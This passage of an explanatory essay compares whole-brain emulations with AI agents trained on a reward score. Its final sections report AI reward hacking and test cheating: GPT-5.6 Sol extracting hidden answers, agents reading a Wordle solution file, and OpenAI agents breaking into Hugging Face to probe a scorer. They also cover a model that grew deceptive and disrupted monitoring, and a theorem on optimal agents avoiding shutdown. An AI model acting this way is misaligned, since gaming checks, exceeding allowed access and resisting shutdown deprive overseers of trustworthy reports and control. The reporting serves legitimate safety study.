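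Other researchers use training openly. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use the fly's connectome as the layout of a network that learns to control a virtual body by reinforcement learning. This could show whether a fly's wiring is a good design for a controller. But a network trained this way is a task-focused agent, so it won't necessarily walk like a fly.

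A model can be informative even when some of its values come from training. Lappalainen and colleagues, whose model Eon used for vision, kept the measured wiring of 64 types of visual neuron and trained the unknown values until the network could detect motion. The simulated neurons' activity agreed with the findings of about 25 earlier studies, which hadn't been used in training. The wiring had limited the possible solutions enough for training to find one close to the fly's own. The sphinx's makers ran no such test. They trained it to reproduce a fly's walk and judged it by that walk.

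### The male fly and its video games

*Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, September 2026) maps about 166,700 neurons and 125 million synapses in a male fruit fly's central nervous system. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, call it the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. The reconstruction took 44 person-years of work, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*.

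The new map includes the ventral nerve cord, which Eon's model lacked. Another map published in 2026, of a female's brain and nerve cord, suggests why the cord matters. Neuroscience News' *Complete Drosophila Nervous System Mapped* reports that control of walking and flight is spread across many local circuits instead of being concentrated in the brain. With the cord in the model, researchers can in principle follow a signal from the eye or tongue to the neurons that move the legs, though they would still need to model the muscles.

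Within days, programmers were using the male fly's connectome to play video games. Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly’s Brain* (2026) describes a version of the shooting game Doom in which each frame stimulates the fly's sensory neurons and the resulting activity works the controls. When the player takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine neurons as a learning signal. Another demonstration uses the connectome to control Mario in Super Mario 64, where he jumps about and keeps bumping into walls. Other programmers linked the connectome to Minecraft or trained it to make the poses from the song "Y.M.C.A."

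In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) examines how the demonstrations worked and concludes that most of those whose source he could find don't run a full loop from sensation to movement. The title refers to a video in which the fly slices blocks in time to music. The video's creator said he had trained the fly heavily on one song and that it couldn't play others. The fly made little use of what it saw, so it had mostly learned one sequence of moves.

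Some programmers trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome, while others adjusted the strengths of its connections until the network did what they wanted. Either way, the trained parts could learn the game with little help from the fly's wiring. Mineault enjoyed the demonstrations but considers a full loop through an intact connectome an unsolved research problem.

### Worms, fish and a human-sized network

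*C. elegans* should be the easiest animal to emulate, since it has so few neurons and researchers have had its connectome since the 1980s. BAAIWorm, a model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, represents the worm's neurons in much more detail than Shiu's model represents a fly's. The model neurons have realistic shapes and several electrical compartments, and its builders fitted the network to recordings of neural activity in real worms. The virtual worm zigzags towards a target much as a living one does. Zanichelli and colleagues report in their survey that worm models can now reproduce specific behaviours, which is far short of a worm's full range of behaviour.

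Emulating a worm is difficult partly because its neurons also communicate without synapses. They release chemicals that drift to other cells, and even a perfect connectome would leave these signals out. Shiu and colleagues cite experiments in which the worm's wiring alone poorly predicted how activity spread from one neuron to another.

Researchers can test a model of a zebrafish larva against the animal's neural activity as well as its behaviour. The larvae are transparent, so a microscope can record most of the brain while the animal is alive. ZAPBench, a benchmark built on such recordings, measures how well programs predict what a larva's neurons will do next from what they have just done. This test is harder to pass than one based on a video of a walking fly, because a model has to predict the activity of thousands of individual neurons.

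A high score wouldn't prove that a model was an emulation, since a program like the diary model could get one from statistical patterns alone. Even when a model has the right wiring, several different sets of synapse strengths can often fit the same recording. Researchers can tell these sets apart by silencing or stimulating neurons and checking whether the model responds as the fish does, which Zanichelli and colleagues recommend.

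The models become less faithful as the brains get larger. BAAIWorm has detailed neurons and measured wiring, Shiu's fly model has simple neurons and measured wiring, and Fudan University's human-sized simulation has simple neurons and estimated wiring. No one has yet shown that a model can be as large as a human brain and keep the measurements that make it a copy.

### From a generic fly to a particular person

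After Eon's demonstration, its co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross wrote that moving from a fly to a mouse was only a question of scale. Eon hopes to emulate a mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons, within two years. It had raised $3.5 million by the end of 2025, while Schons estimates that emulating a mouse brain would cost roughly $1 billion.

Differences between individual brains are an obstacle too, along with money and computing power. Shiu's model could predict feeding responses in flies other than the one whose brain the consortium had sliced up. Mineault explains that this worked because fly brains are very alike and much of what flies do comes from inborn wiring. Learning plays a much larger part in the mammalian cortex, so researchers could learn much less from a model of one person about another person's friendships or skills, which an individual emulation has to reproduce.

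As of October 2026, no whole-brain model is known to learn over days or to reproduce the habits of an individual animal. Shiu's model has fixed connection strengths. Eon acknowledges that its fly largely lacks learning, hunger and other internal states, whereas a living fly reacts differently to sugar when it is full. The dopamine signal in the Doom project is meant to produce a kind of learning, but a better score wouldn't show that the model learns as a fly does.

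Researchers have made more progress with small parts of brains. Januszewski and Jain describe a study led by Columbia University that combined a connectome with other data to model learning in part of the elephantnose fish's hindbrain. They call this the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain so far. It covers only one circuit, so it can't show whether a whole animal would keep its character while it learned. But the same approach might supply some of the missing rules of plasticity.

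The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* considers an "upload" only a generic model if it doesn't carry an individual's memories. Researchers could test for this in an animal long before they could in a person. They could train one fly to avoid a smell that its untrained siblings like, then scan and model the brains of that fly and one sibling. If the modellers didn't know which brain was which, and only the trained fly's model avoided the smell, the scan would have captured a memory.

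Fish may offer a way to check the rest of the model at the same time. Fish Fire&Wire, a preliminary dataset that Google's researchers helped to release, contains the neural activity and wiring of a single zebrafish larva. Modellers can use such data to compare an emulation with the animal it came from, instead of with others of its species.

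## How would an emulated person behave in a realistic environment?

Suppose engineers made a faithful emulation of a particular shopkeeper and gave it a body, a shop and customers. It would run the shop much as she would have, because that is what "faithful" means. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, if the emulation starts in the shopkeeper's state, follows the same rule for how that state changes and receives the inputs she would have received, its state matches hers after one step, and therefore after every later step, apart from the effects of noise. This also holds in situations she never met, because the rule applies to any input.

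An emulated person would want many things at once, as people do. An emulated shopkeeper would want the shop to make money, but she would also want her lunch, her daughter's good opinion and an excuse to avoid a wholesaler she fell out with years ago. She would tire in the afternoon, get bored with counting stock and stop to talk to a regular customer. She might promise to open on Sunday, feel bound by the promise, and still change her mind on Saturday night because her sister was ill. If her landlord asked her to sell faulty kettles, she might refuse, but a faithful emulation of a less scrupulous shopkeeper would sell them.

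The writer Holden Karnofsky calls emulated people "digital people". In *Digital People FAQ*, he imagines a simulation of the reader that reacts to virtual hunger, virtual weather and a virtual inbox just as the reader would. He compares it to the footballer Jerry Rice in the video game Madden NFL 98, a crude figure that runs, catches and sometimes drops the ball. He asks readers to imagine designers improving this figure until it jokes with its virtual children and files its virtual taxes exactly as Rice would.

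The analogy conveys the behaviour well but blurs the difference between simulation and emulation. Designers could improve a game character for decades by watching Rice without copying anything in his brain. Karnofsky's term is also broader than "emulated person" because it includes digital beings not copied from a brain, and he thinks it reasonably likely that digital people will soon be quite different from today's humans. The argument from copying doesn't show how such beings would behave.

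### Does copying the brain copy the behaviour?

The argument assumes that the brain's processes and inputs together determine what a person does, and that the model captures those processes. Philosophers and scientists have doubts about both assumptions.

Someone who believes that a non-physical mind steers the brain will reject the first assumption, because a scan would miss the mind. Other critics of physicalism (the view that everything depends on the physical) can accept it, because they think that experience accompanies brain activity without changing it. Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that an emulation could fill a human social role without any strong metaphysical assumptions being true. That goes slightly too far, because the first view would have to be false, but they do separately list a related assumption, that a computer can calculate everything the brain does that affects behaviour.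 They regard emulation as a way to test this, because if the assumption were false, a model with accurate data should differ from the living brain in some major way.

A brain scan might also leave out too much of the body. The spinal cord has about 13.5 million neurons, and some of what people learn about moving seems to be stored there. Engineers who scanned only the brain could attach a generic spinal cord and let the two adapt, but Sandberg and Bostrom warn that this might take months, during which the simulated body would be essentially paralysed. People with spinal injuries remain the same people, so the shopkeeper's character should survive, though her days would look very different. Scanning the spinal cord too would add little work.

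The brain's chemistry poses a problem for the second assumption. Robert Long (2022) discusses an objection from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who argues that the brain's specific chemical and biological details are essential to how it works, so silicon parts can't simply replace neurons. The dispute is mainly about consciousness, but if Godfrey-Smith is right about how brains function, the objection applies to behaviour too. Modellers could simulate the chemistry in software if they had enough computing power.

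Leaving out even part of the brain's chemistry could change how an emulation behaves. The 2008 roadmap lists about 10 major neurotransmitters and more than 200 neuromodulators, and predicts that researchers will find more. Because these substances affect mood and learning, an emulation missing one might keep the shopkeeper's memories but get angry more often. Small errors in the emulation's learning rules would also add up over time.

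Memories may be easier to capture. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 22 people who work on preserving human bodies or brains in the hope of reviving them later. Of the 21 who gave a standard answer, 17 agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths rather than molecular details. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that this group has reasons to be hopeful. Four respondents said that no indirect measurement could convince them that a preserved brain still held most of its owner's memories.

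A scan of dead tissue would miss anything the brain held only as ongoing activity. Sandberg and Bostrom expect an emulated person to wake up with amnesia for the time just before the scan. They don't expect anything worse, because people whose brain activity temporarily stopped when they nearly drowned in cold water have recovered.

### Behaviour, consciousness and identity

Karnofsky argues that an emulated person would be conscious, which is a separate question from how she would act. He imagines someone replacing his own neurons one at a time with digital devices that send exactly the signals the old neurons would have sent. His behaviour would never change, so he would never remark that his thoughts were becoming less vivid. He concludes that his experience would survive the replacement of every neuron.

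This argument is about experience. It can't support the claim that copying a brain copies behaviour, because it assumes perfect replacements, and the hard question is whether anyone can make them. Karnofsky's other argument has the same limit. He points out that a digital copy of him would insist that it was conscious, just as he does. A faithful emulation would say this whether or not it was true, so its testimony is weak evidence that it is conscious, though this doesn't prevent us from predicting its behaviour.

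Karnofsky treats consciousness and behavior as separate questions. He writes that if digital people weren't conscious, they would still believe they were and could still do the same work. But if consciousness changed what people do in a way that a computer couldn't reproduce, the emulation would behave differently and so wouldn't be faithful.

An observer can also predict what the emulated shopkeeper will order from her suppliers without deciding whether she is the same person as the original. McKenzie and colleagues found their respondents divided on whether an emulation could count as a genuine revival of the person who died. But what the shopkeeper believes about her own identity will affect what she does. If she thinks she is the same woman, she will expect to keep her savings and her marriage. If she thinks she is a copy, she may grieve for the original or feel free of promises she remembers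 making.

### What the surroundings must supply

The argument from copying requires an accurate copy of the brain and the right inputs to it. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a loop between separate models of the brain, the body and the environment, like the one used for Eon's virtual fly. Engineers could instead give the brain model a robot body in the real world.

The roadmap distinguishes between adequate and convincing models of the body and environment. An adequate body gives the emulation enough of the right information to function and act, and an adequate environment lets engineers check how the emulation is working. Convincing versions would be hard or impossible to tell from the real thing. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that the technology of 2008, such as game engines and the online world Second Life, might already be adequate for testing. They thought an emulated person might need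 a convincing environment for long-term mental health, because they would probably feel confined and understimulated in a merely adequate one.

| What the person needs | What it is for | How hard it looked in 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Balance, muscle stretch and limb position | Standing, walking and reaching | Balance is easy, but standing and walking may need complex models |
| Body chemistry, including nutrients, hormones, blood gases and immune signals | Hunger, thirst and other effects of the body on the brain | 2,000 to 2,500 compounds, which mostly change over seconds or longer |
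| Sight and sound | Finding things, and recognising and talking to people | Games and films had already solved much of it |
| Touch | Skilled work with the hands | May need updating 1,000 times a second or more |
| Smell and taste | Eating | No one had simulated them for virtual reality |

Computing power isn't the main obstacle to building a realistic environment. The roadmap estimates that a convincing environment for all the senses would take several hundred trillion operations per second, less than a ten-thousandth of the LessWrong memo's estimate for the brain itself. People also tolerate some inaccuracy. In a study that Sandberg and Bostrom cite, they accepted a 20% change in an object's length when they weren't attending to it, and a 3% change when they were.

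The simulated body chemistry has to respond to what the person does. If the shopkeeper skips lunch, she should get hungry, and if she runs for a bus, she should get out of breath. Sandberg and Bostrom think simple models of nutrients and hormones could produce a realistic response to eating. Reproducing what a month of bad sleep or worry does to the body would presumably take much more.

Designers will be tempted to leave out the unpleasant parts of having a body. In *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)*, Karnofsky invents a woman called Alice who wakes up digital, a few inches taller, free of chronic back pain and no longer needing to watch what she eats. Most people would gladly accept these changes, but each one removes something that shaped how the original person lived. An emulated shopkeeper who never gets hungry has no reason to close for lunch, and may stop seeing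 the friend she used to eat with. The more designers improve on the original body, the harder it is to predict how the emulated person will live from how the original did.

The surroundings also have to run at the same speed as the brain. Engineers could slow a virtual world to match without the emulated person noticing, but they couldn't slow down her family outside it. If she ran 65 times slower than real time, as Fudan University's simulation did at its fastest, a phone call that seemed to her to last 10 minutes would take her daughter nearly 11 hours. Until emulations ran at close to normal speed, her only company would be other slow emulations or characters in a program.

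A virtual workplace is much easier to provide than everything a person needs for a full life. Karnofsky points out that a digital person could do most remote work from a simple virtual room with a virtual computer, and could talk to colleagues by video. In a scenario he sketches, the law also guarantees new digital people ample virtual food and water, protection from violence, some money, the chance to earn more, and a veto over significant changes to their surroundings. They have each other for company, and they make friends and marry.

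### What happens to people without these things

Engineers might start a new emulation in an empty virtual room because that would be simplest to build. Experiments on sensory deprivation suggest how a healthy person reacts to something similar. At McGill University in the 1950s, students lay on a soft bed in a quiet cubicle, wearing translucent goggles and cardboard cuffs over their hands. Time's *Twilight of the Brain* reported that some gave up after one day despite a $20 wage, while others lasted six days. One student saw a small rocket ship fire at him and felt the pellets hit his arm. The visions stopped when the students left, but for hours afterwards they had headaches and couldn't study.

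The US Army then paid for a larger and better-controlled series of experiments, reported in *Experimental Studies of Sensory Deprivation and Social Isolation* (Myers, Murphy and colleagues, 1966). From a pool of 551 soldiers, 401 volunteered. The researchers chose 176 of the volunteers at random to spend 96 hours alone in dark, soundproof cubicles measuring 7 by 9 feet, with a bed, a toilet, water and a liquid diet. Another 176 lived almost normally nearby. The men in the cubicles could leave whenever they asked.

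More than a third left early. The men in the cubicles were bored and lost track of time, and many had planned to fill the hours with exercise but found it hard to follow through. Often they didn't eat even when they were hungry, and they lost 4.5 pounds on average. They did worse than the comparison group on complex mental tasks but better on simple ones, such as listening for a sound. The less intelligent men also became easier to sway with simple propaganda. Half of the men in the cubicles said they would volunteer again, compared with seven in eight of the comparison group.

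The visions were less significant than they had seemed at McGill, because men in the comparison group reported equally frequent and vivid visions after a short time in the dark.

A living person kept in a blank room could lie on her bed, fail at complicated tasks and drop her plans. Engineers who saw an emulated person do the same might decide that the scan had gone wrong, but they would need to see how she behaved in better surroundings before blaming the brain model. The Army results probably understate the effects, as Myers and colleagues note, because the soldiers were healthy, screened volunteers and the ones who left early missed the later tests.

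Some daily habits persisted without cues from the surroundings. The men had no daylight and no watches, yet the 29 with complete records ate, drank and used the toilet more by day than by night throughout the four days. Potter (1970) found that people in deprivation slept much more than usual at first and returned to roughly normal by the fourth day. An emulated person's brain model would need to include this internal rhythm, and her environment would need a virtual sunrise to keep it in step with everyone else's.

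The kind of stimulation matters as well as the amount. Zubek and Welch (1963), in *Electroencephalographic Changes after Prolonged Sensory and Perceptual Deprivation*, compared seven days of darkness and silence with seven days of featureless light and steady noise. The light and noise slowed the electrical rhythms at the back of the brain significantly more. A bright but empty virtual world might therefore be worse for a person than a dark one, though a slower brain rhythm doesn't necessarily mean worse behaviour. Zubek (1970), in *EEG changes after 1, 4, and 7 days of sensory deprivation*, later compared different lengths of time in the dark and found slowing in every group, but no sign that it grew with time. Harper and Zubek (1976), in *Changes in critical flicker frequency during prolonged visual deprivation*, found that a week of seeing only darkness or uniform light made no significant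 difference to how well people detected flicker.

Loneliness accounts for only part of the effect. In an experiment reported in *Psycho-Endocrine Effects of Perceptual and Social Isolation* (Persky, Zuckerman and colleagues, 1966), young men spent eight hours alone, with and without restrictions on what they could sense. With the restrictions, they became more anxious and depressed, and their levels of several hormones rose further. A body model without hormones would therefore miss part of how a person reacts to losing company and sensation.

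Expectations can produce some of the same symptoms. Martin Orne and Karl Scheibe (1964) put 20 male students, one at a time, in an ordinary well-lit room for four hours, with a sandwich, iced water and sums to do if they liked. They could hear birds and traffic outside. For half of the students, the experimenter wore a white coat, asked about fainting spells, left a tray marked "Emergency Tray" in view, had them sign a release form and showed them a red alarm button. He told the other half that they were a control group.

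The students who expected trouble grew restless, and some saw the walls waver or the light turn yellow. They did worse on 13 of 14 before-and-after measures. Six of those differences were significant, but by a lenient standard that would produce one or two such results by chance. One student pressed the alarm. The groups were small, and Orne and Scheibe don't claim that real deprivation is harmless. But the McGill students, and to some extent the soldiers, had plenty of cues that something unpleasant was coming, and those cues may have caused part of what they went through.

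All of these stays lasted a week or less, but an emulated person might live for years. Prisons, polar stations and simulated space missions isolate people for much longer. A prisoner in solitary confinement usually has light, noise and regular meals, but very little company and no choice about being there. An emulated person alone in a furnished virtual room that she couldn't leave would be in a similar position. Winter crews in Antarctica have colleagues, work and a timetable, as did the six men who spent 520 days in a mock spacecraft in Moscow for the Mars-500 experiment. A few early emulated people sharing a small virtual town would be more like these crews. None of these comparisons is exact, because prison adds punishment, Antarctica adds danger, and mission planners choose crews who are likely to cope.

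### Knowing that one is an emulation

The shopkeeper would remember agreeing to a scan, so even in a perfect virtual high street she might soon realize she was an emulation. In Karnofsky's scenario, the law requires that digital people be fully informed of their situation. The original never received this news, but by definition the emulated person would react to it as the original would have. Nobody has ever received such news, so there is no record of how people react to it.

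In his second sketch, Karnofsky guesses at one way a digital person might react to being a temporary copy. A digital person with a deadline orders a temporary copy of himself to write half of a report, then wakes in a hotel room and finds that he is the copy. He objects that he wanted to make a copy, not to be one, and asks whether he will die and what happens if he refuses. His other self appeals to their family and colleagues, then offers him a slow retirement, and finally a permanent life as something like an identical twin. The story is fiction and proves nothing, but a faithful copy of a person, made to do some work, would object to whatever that person would object to in the same position.

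*Alignment as uploading with more steps* reaches a similar view by introspection. Its author doubts that he would scheme against his original if he were the emulation, but he thinks an emulation whose original made it work constantly for no reward might try to escape and take over the original's life.

Asking people before the scan would be one way to find out more. Karnofsky expects most people to imagine such a conversation before they agree to make a copy, and suggests that companies could require a consultation. Their answers would help somewhat, but people are bad at predicting their own behavior in unfamiliar conditions. Myers and colleagues showed every soldier the cubicle and urged him not to volunteer unless he seriously intended to stay for four days, yet more than a third of the men who went in asked to come out early.

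What engineers tell an emulated person could also change how she feels. If they warned her to expect numbness or a sense of unreality, and showed her an alarm button, Orne and Scheibe's results suggest that she might report both feelings even if the model were perfect. Orne and Scheibe recommend keeping the sensory deprivation the same and varying what people are led to expect. This comparison would be cleaner with an emulation than with students, because engineers could start her several times from the same state and give her a different briefing each time. They would also have to consider whether the experiment is ethical, since she may be conscious.

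### Growing apart from the original

A scan that slices the brain leaves no living original, so the emulation can be compared only with the life the original would have led, or with another copy from the same scan. In either case, the two begin to differ as soon as their inputs do, even if both follow exactly the same rule. Karnofsky expects each digital person to think just like the original at first, and their experiences and styles of thinking to diverge over time. According to *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, an emulation of a living person would have to keep studying her just to maintain a perfect understanding of her goals.

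This kind of divergence is normal and doesn't show that the emulation has failed. If the original shopkeeper moved to another country, her friends would expect her to have changed after ten years, and would still consider her the same person. An emulation that never changed would be less faithful than one that did, because the original's brain learned from experience.

Because an emulated person would change with experience, errors in the model would be harder to spot. If an emulated shopkeeper becomes short-tempered after a year, the cause might be her new life, random noise or a mistake in the model. Engineers could run two copies in identical surroundings to see the effect of noise alone, and two in different surroundings to see the effect of experience. *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* suggests that comparisons like this could teach social scientists things they can rarely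 learn today. But a mistake in the model would affect every copy in the same way, so comparing copies wouldn't expose it. To find it, engineers would need records of the original person or the judgement of people who knew her, and both become less useful the longer the emulated person has lived her own life.

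## How does an agent trained on a score behave?

The designers of a task-focused agent choose a score. Training starts from what the agent can already do and changes it in whatever way raises that score. Engineers can judge an emulated person by comparing her with the person they copied, but a task-focused agent has no original to compare it with.

### How reward changes behaviour

Reinforcement learning makes actions that came before high reward more likely in similar situations, and actions that came before low reward less likely, regardless of why the actions earned those rewards.

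For example, a language model might make four attempts to repair a faulty program, and an automatic test might score each attempt 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. If one attempt passes, the average score is 0.25. A simple training program would reinforce what the model did in the passing attempt with a weight of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and discourage what it did in each of the others with a weight of 0.25. The weights depend only on the scores, so the model gets better at whatever made the attempt pass, whether that was finding the fault or recognising the test's inputs and printing the expected answers.

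Over a whole task, training tries to maximise the expected sum of discounted rewards:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

Here π is the policy and J(π) is its overall score. The rewards are r₀ at the first step, r₁ at the next, and so on. The discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one, and with γ at 0.9 it counts for less than 0.003%. E stands for the average over everything that depends on chance, including the policy's random choices.

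Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, write the same quantity as a sum over all the states the world could be in:

J(π) = Σ f(s) × R(s)

R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and f(s) is how often the agent can expect to be there, with later visits discounted. A state affects the total only through its reward, so if two states have the same reward, the total is the same whichever one the agent brings about.

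Suppose a cleaning robot gets one point for each room it cleans. It cleans 10 rooms an hour if it steers around the vases and 10.1 if it knocks them over. The second policy scores higher whether the vases cost five dollars or five million. The designers could subtract a penalty for each breakage, but they would have to think of vases first. Until then, the vases would affect the score only indirectly. For instance, if broken china punctured the robot's wheels, the best policy would avoid breaking vases.

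This describes the policy with the highest possible score, which real training rarely reaches. An agent that was careful before training may stay careful if being careful doesn't lower its score.

Designers also put the wrong things into the reward. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out that reward functions often mix what people want with what they believe will help them get it. For example, a manager might reward a sales agent for each call because calls usually lead to sales, and the agent may then make many calls whether or not they produce sales.

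### The CoastRunners boat

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known case of this kind of mistake, involving an agent that the company trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people think the aim is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, and the researchers assumed that an agent with a high score would also race well.

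The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and hit three targets over and over, timing each lap to reach them just after they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track. On average it still scored about 20% more than human players.

DeepMind (2020) explains that rewarding the agent for hitting targets in CoastRunners changed which policy was best. Designers often add rewards along the way because an agent learns slowly if it is rewarded only at the end. These extra rewards don't change the best policy if going round in a circle earns nothing overall, but in CoastRunners the agent could gain points by circling.

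OpenAI suggested that an agent trained on human demonstrations would have finished the race, since nearly all humans would try to. The agent controlling the boat had no demonstrations to start from, and its training never required it to learn what a race was.

### Cheating in 2025 and 2026

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about what their users are likely to want, but many of them still cheat. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, found cheating when it tried to measure the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses forbidden strategies. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

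METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the model's cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
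| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement, and notes that the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before METR published it, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was open, because OpenAI's monitoring could catch it. A later model that seemed to cheat much less might only have learned to hide its cheating.

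Agents and people both cheat on tests, but apparently in different ways. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* quotes METR as saying that agents cheat "in flagrant and elaborate ways that we believe humans would not consider". On one difficult programming task, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts.

Telling a model not to cheat sometimes has little effect. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reproduces a METR test from 2025 that compared different instructions. The rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original instructions and stayed at 80% when "Please do not cheat" was added. It was 95% when the instructions asked for only the methods that the task's designer likely intended, and 70% when they pleaded with the model not to reward hack. Rogero wrote his review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced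 AI, but he reports conflicting evidence on whether more capable models hack more. In two of the studies he cites, they generally did, with exceptions for one company's models in each, and a third study found the opposite.

Whether an agent cheats also depends on how easy cheating is. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on the word game Wordle while a file containing the solution sat somewhere on the computer. The test had six levels of difficulty, from a file in plain view to an encrypted one buried among many folders, and each model played 30 times at each level. The average rate of cheating fell with each increase in difficulty. Two of the models cheated every time when the file was in plain view and never when it was harder to reach. This fits an agent that takes the easiest route to a score, though in some runs the model may have failed to find the file.

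None of this shows that training causes the cheating, because the models might have learned it from human writing. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested the effect of training directly in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They trained gpt-oss-20b, a small, publicly released OpenAI model, by reinforcement learning on programming tasks that rewarded cheating. They then gave it new tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so it could pass only by cheating. Its cheating rate on one set of these tasks rose from 3% to 38%. They had chosen training tasks that were easy to exploit, so the size of the increase is a poor guide to the effect of ordinary training, but an increase is what one would expect when training rewards cheating.

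Learning to cheat can also change how a model behaves in other situations. According to Rogero, Anthropic found in late 2025 that a model which learned to reward hack became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. When the company then trained it on human feedback, the bad behaviour disappeared from casual chats but remained in more complex tasks.

Anthropic had more success in stopping the habit from spreading with "inoculation prompting", which means telling the model during training that reward hacking is allowed. The model can still earn reward by cheating, but it is then following instructions. Other researchers have found gaps in the method, and nobody fully understands why it works. The result suggests that what a model learns from a reward depends partly on what the rewarded act meant in context, which the formula for J(π) leaves out.

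The most serious case so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 700 agents took part. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. The investigators concluded that the agents broke in mainly to understand how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. In their written reasoning, the agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their assignment. The investigators relied heavily on AI tools to read the enormous record, so their account may miss some of what happened.

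### Why many goals favour power

Breaking into a computer to pass a test illustrates a more general worry. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro in 2008, and later the philosopher Nick Bostrom, argued that agents with very different final goals would often pursue the same intermediate ones, such as getting money, gaining computing power and staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, imagined a machine that turned the whole planet into computers to prove a famous mathematical conjecture.

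Critics replied that this projects human ambition onto machines. Turner and colleagues tried to show that the tendency can arise from the structure of the agent's options, without any human-like drive.

In a simple example, an agent can either let someone switch it off permanently or stay on and settle in one of three rooms. Its reward depends only on where it ends up, and each of the four outcomes has a different reward. There are 24 ways to assign the four rewards to the four outcomes. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, and one of the rooms does in the other 18. The best policy therefore avoids shutdown in 75% of cases, and with 99 rooms it would do so in 99%.

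The proof uses the same idea. If shutdown is best under a reward function, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of the rooms gives a function under which that room is best. Reward functions for which the room is best are therefore at least as common as those for which shutdown is best, and adding more rooms reduces the share for which shutdown is best.

Turner and colleagues also define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

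POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from s, and E averages over many possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that, and the fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a permanent shutdown state has a power of 1/2, because the agent must take the reward there. A state where it can choose the better of two permanent outcomes has a power of 2/3.

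The theorem about shutdown has several conditions, and they limit what it says about real agents.

| Condition | Limit |
|---|---|
| The agent follows an optimal policy | Trained agents are rarely optimal at complicated tasks |
| The environment is finite and the agent can see all of it | Most real tasks hide something |
| The agent maximises its average reward over unlimited time, with γ equal to 1 | For an agent that discounts the future, the related result needs symmetries that few environments have |
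| Shutdown is one permanent state, and staying on leaves other lasting outcomes open | Some tasks have no such choice |
| "Most" reward functions means most rearrangements of the rewards, all counted equally | Designers choose rewards on purpose, not at random |

The last condition probably matters most, because a designer could give shutdown the highest reward, and the best policy would then be to accept it. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but warn that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

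People also sometimes read too much into the theorem. It predicts where an optimal agent tends to end up, not the route it takes. The idea that such agents would gather resources at the expense of others is a conjecture in the paper, not a result. Keeping options open can even make an agent more careful. The same mathematics suggests that optimal policies tend to avoid breaking a vase early on, because the break can't be undone. The robot that earned more by knocking vases over is an exception, since the theorem applies to most reward functions, not all.

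Agents have so far shown little sign of seeking long-term power. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, found that agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish hard tasks, or to appear to finish them. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. A plausible reason is that training tasks usually end after minutes or hours, so an agent earns nothing for control it would gain later. In the later Hugging Face attack, the agents gained access they weren't supposed to have, but METR's interpretation is that they wanted it for the test.

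### Is reward the agent's goal?

The theorem describes the policies that earn the most reward, but Alexander Turner, its first author, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a trained agent need not want reward. This is because reward strengthens whatever thinking led to it, and he argues that this thinking is usually about something other than reward.

His example is a person who goes out for pizza with friends. The taste triggers a reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led there, such as that the shop is nearby or that the friends will be fun to see. Few of those thoughts are about reward, so the person comes to care about pizza and friends. He makes a similar point about a robot trained by someone who presses a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. If the robot later works out what the button does, it could seize the button and press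 it all day. But that would train it to press the button instead of tidying up, so a robot already trained to tidy up may choose not to.

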